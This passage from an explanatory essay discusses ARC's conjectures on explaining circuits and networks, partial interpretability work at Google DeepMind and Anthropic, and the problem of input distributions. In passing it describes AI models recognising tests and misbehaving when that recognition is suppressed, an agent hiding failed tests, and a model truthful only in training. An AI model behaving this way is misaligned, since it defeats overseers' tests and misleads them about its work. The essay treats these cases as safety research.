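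The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits, and they are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit still has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

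The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm V, which takes a circuit and some advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The conjecture is much weaker with 99% than with 100%, because the advice only has to be good evidence, not a proof. With 100%, V could never accept a false claim, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

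ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit always returns 1. This didn't work, partly because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it got 1 every time. Sampling would have passed the test without advice, as it does when we drop the word "mechanistic" from the matching sampling principle.

### From circuits to networks

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version for neural networks, so they first had to find random networks that behave like random functions. Otherwise, a pattern in the outputs that looks surprising might be expected. Their main result is that very wide networks behave this way only if the activation function is non-linear and has an average of zero on standard Gaussian inputs.

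ReLU fails this condition because its average is 0.399. Over random weights, the values that two uncorrelated inputs produce at a given neuron have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.68 after four. In a deep network, all inputs therefore end up looking much the same. If we subtract 0.399 from ReLU, the correlation shrinks instead. A correlation of 0.5 between two inputs falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.23 after four. The activation function tanh also meets the condition, because its negative and positive values cancel.

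They then propose a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes every output negative, but this isn't rare enough. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none, and a checker that accepts all of those can't reject 99% of random networks. Defining the coincidence using only half of the outputs would fix this. With n = 20, an average of about 1,024 inputs would then make all 10 of those outputs negative, as in the circuit example.

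Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their theorem is weaker than the corresponding result for circuits because the dependence between a network's outputs shrinks more slowly. But tanh networks are closer than reversible circuits to what ARC cares about.

### What a counterexample would look like

Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the original conjecture is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits to be common and to exist inside AI models. ARC says a disproof might cause it to lose faith in its whole approach and change direction.

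A single strange circuit would probably not be enough for a disproof. Using it as a counterexample would require showing that it has the property, and a short proof of that would itself be an explanation. Neyman points out that a disproof could avoid this problem by showing that every possible checker misses some circuit with the property, without identifying one. He also reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, although small circuits may be easier to explain than large ones.

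The principle doesn't require a reason for every oddity. Hilton gives the example of statements that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should be true by luck. The principle requires a reason only if far more than ten are true.

The most awkward case in mathematics may be the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, we expect no such grids once the size is large enough, yet mathematicians have found them at hundreds of sizes. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, but when Matolcsi was at ARC, the team couldn't find a simple argument for it. He thought ARC was committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it is true for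 a simple reason that everyone has missed.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano imagines simulating billiard balls and finding that they gather on one side of the table. He says that in essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to roughly agree with the experiment. This is evidence for his view, but the historical record is biased in its favour, because people tend to study and remember problems that turn out to have answers. In August 2026, he presented a newer formal version of the conjecture in the talk *Explaining computational phenomena*, where he also argued that people may be able to find the explanations efficiently.

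### Knowing one part

Most of what interpretability researchers learn about networks is partial. They may know what one component does, or how to correct a fault, without being able to calculate how often the model fails. ARC itself knows what five neurons do in the 432-parameter network, but can't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. Such knowledge still seems to be a kind of understanding.

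Many researchers now deliberately aim for partial knowledge. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and judges its methods by whether they help solve those problems.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, begins the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity associated with this recognition, suppressed it, and saw some kinds of misbehaviour become more common. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model to do this. They still measured the change by running the altered model many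 times, but their knowledge of its internals let them use sampling to answer a better question.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It once aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey says tools that translate internal activity into text are useful for this, but not yet reliable enough to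 be the main defence.

None of these uses requires an estimate that beats sampling. Suppose an AI agent conceals failed tests in 40 of every 1,000 runs, and researchers reduce this to 5 by suppressing one pattern of activity. They have found something that affects the fault and a way to reduce it. They couldn't have calculated either rate from the weights, but they can measure both by running the model.

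Christiano's answer is that the "messy" remainder could contain the part that matters. For example, if researchers can explain what produces 99% of a model's replies, a harmful behaviour that occurs in one reply in 10,000 could fall entirely within the unexplained 1%. Requiring an estimate to match sampling exposes this kind of gap, at least for behaviour common enough to measure. Christiano says ARC's definition of "explain" is precise enough to make it "obvious that we're not done yet" with the AlgZoo networks.

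This is a good argument against treating partial understanding as complete. It is much weaker against the pragmatic researchers, who don't claim complete understanding and can test whether a particular fix works. Christiano calls both ARC's plan and traditional attempts at full interpretability extremely hard, and says he understands why people try something more pragmatic.

ARC's kind of explanation would also leave out things people want to know. When a reader asked what it would reveal about a chess program, Christiano replied that we would never learn from it that the program isn't trying to win. It would only give a lower probability of winning in games where the program wasn't trying. He also said that a person couldn't learn the rules of chess from it. A researcher who discovered that the program plans three moves ahead would know something that ARC's estimate doesn't provide, even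 if they couldn't predict the result of any game.

### Inputs without a formal distribution

To calculate an average, we need to know how often each input occurs. We can specify this exactly for random bits or Gaussian numbers, but nobody can write down the distribution of messages that people will send to a chatbot. Someone could understand the chatbot perfectly and still be unable to predict its average behaviour, because they don't know enough about people.

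Sampling has the same problem, since it also needs a source of inputs. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, even recent real conversations were an imperfect guide to misbehaviour after release. The sampling test compares two methods on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalise either for failing to predict what people will ask.

Understanding the model could help when the inputs change. Christiano gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Someone who knew this could predict that its accuracy would fall after release, which could not be predicted from its average accuracy on training inputs.

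One way to get a formal distribution is to use a second network that turns random noise into realistic inputs. *Competing with sampling* suggests this for a network that classifies pictures of animals. A generator makes the pictures, and we treat the generator and the classifier as one large network whose input is noise. But one reply in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objected that this "just passes the buck". The generator has to learn from real pictures, so we would then need to explain the generator, including whatever it learned from them.

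Winer answers that data is an exception, and an estimator may learn about it from samples as long as it analyzes the model mechanistically. In the earlier example with Gaussian inputs, estimating only the inputs' mean from samples and then using a formula for the average of ReLU(x) gave a lower MSE than averaging the outputs.

The improvement depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Suppose they are instead +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their mean is still 0 and their variance is still 1, but the true average of ReLU(x) is 0.5, while the formula gives about 0.4. More samples won't correct this error. With 100 samples, the formula's MSE is about 0.012, roughly five times the 0.0025 from sampling, which averages the outputs. Someone can therefore analyse the network perfectly and still do worse than sampling because of a wrong assumption about the inputs.

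Winer accepts that the method needs some assumption about the form of the distribution, but the assumption could be much more flexible than a single Gaussian. For example, one could assume that the data come from an image-generating network of a certain depth with unknown weights. He says ARC has spent very little time on this, but that it is now a set of definite technical questions rather than a problem ARC didn't know how to approach.

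A supposed fact about the data may also really be a fact about the model. For example, someone could "explain" a model's good behaviour by assuming that it receives only inputs on which it behaves well. Christiano replies that explanations should use the simplest facts about the data that are sufficient. It is a simple fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", but an exact description of the inputs on which a model behaves well would be about as complicated as the model itself.

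Winer's exception for data also assumes that nobody has optimised the data to fool us. He accepts that this assumption fails if people tamper with training data. It may also fail because AI systems now receive many of their inputs from other AI systems. If those systems could be deceptive too, the exception wouldn't cover their messages, and ARC would have to analyse the systems that wrote them.
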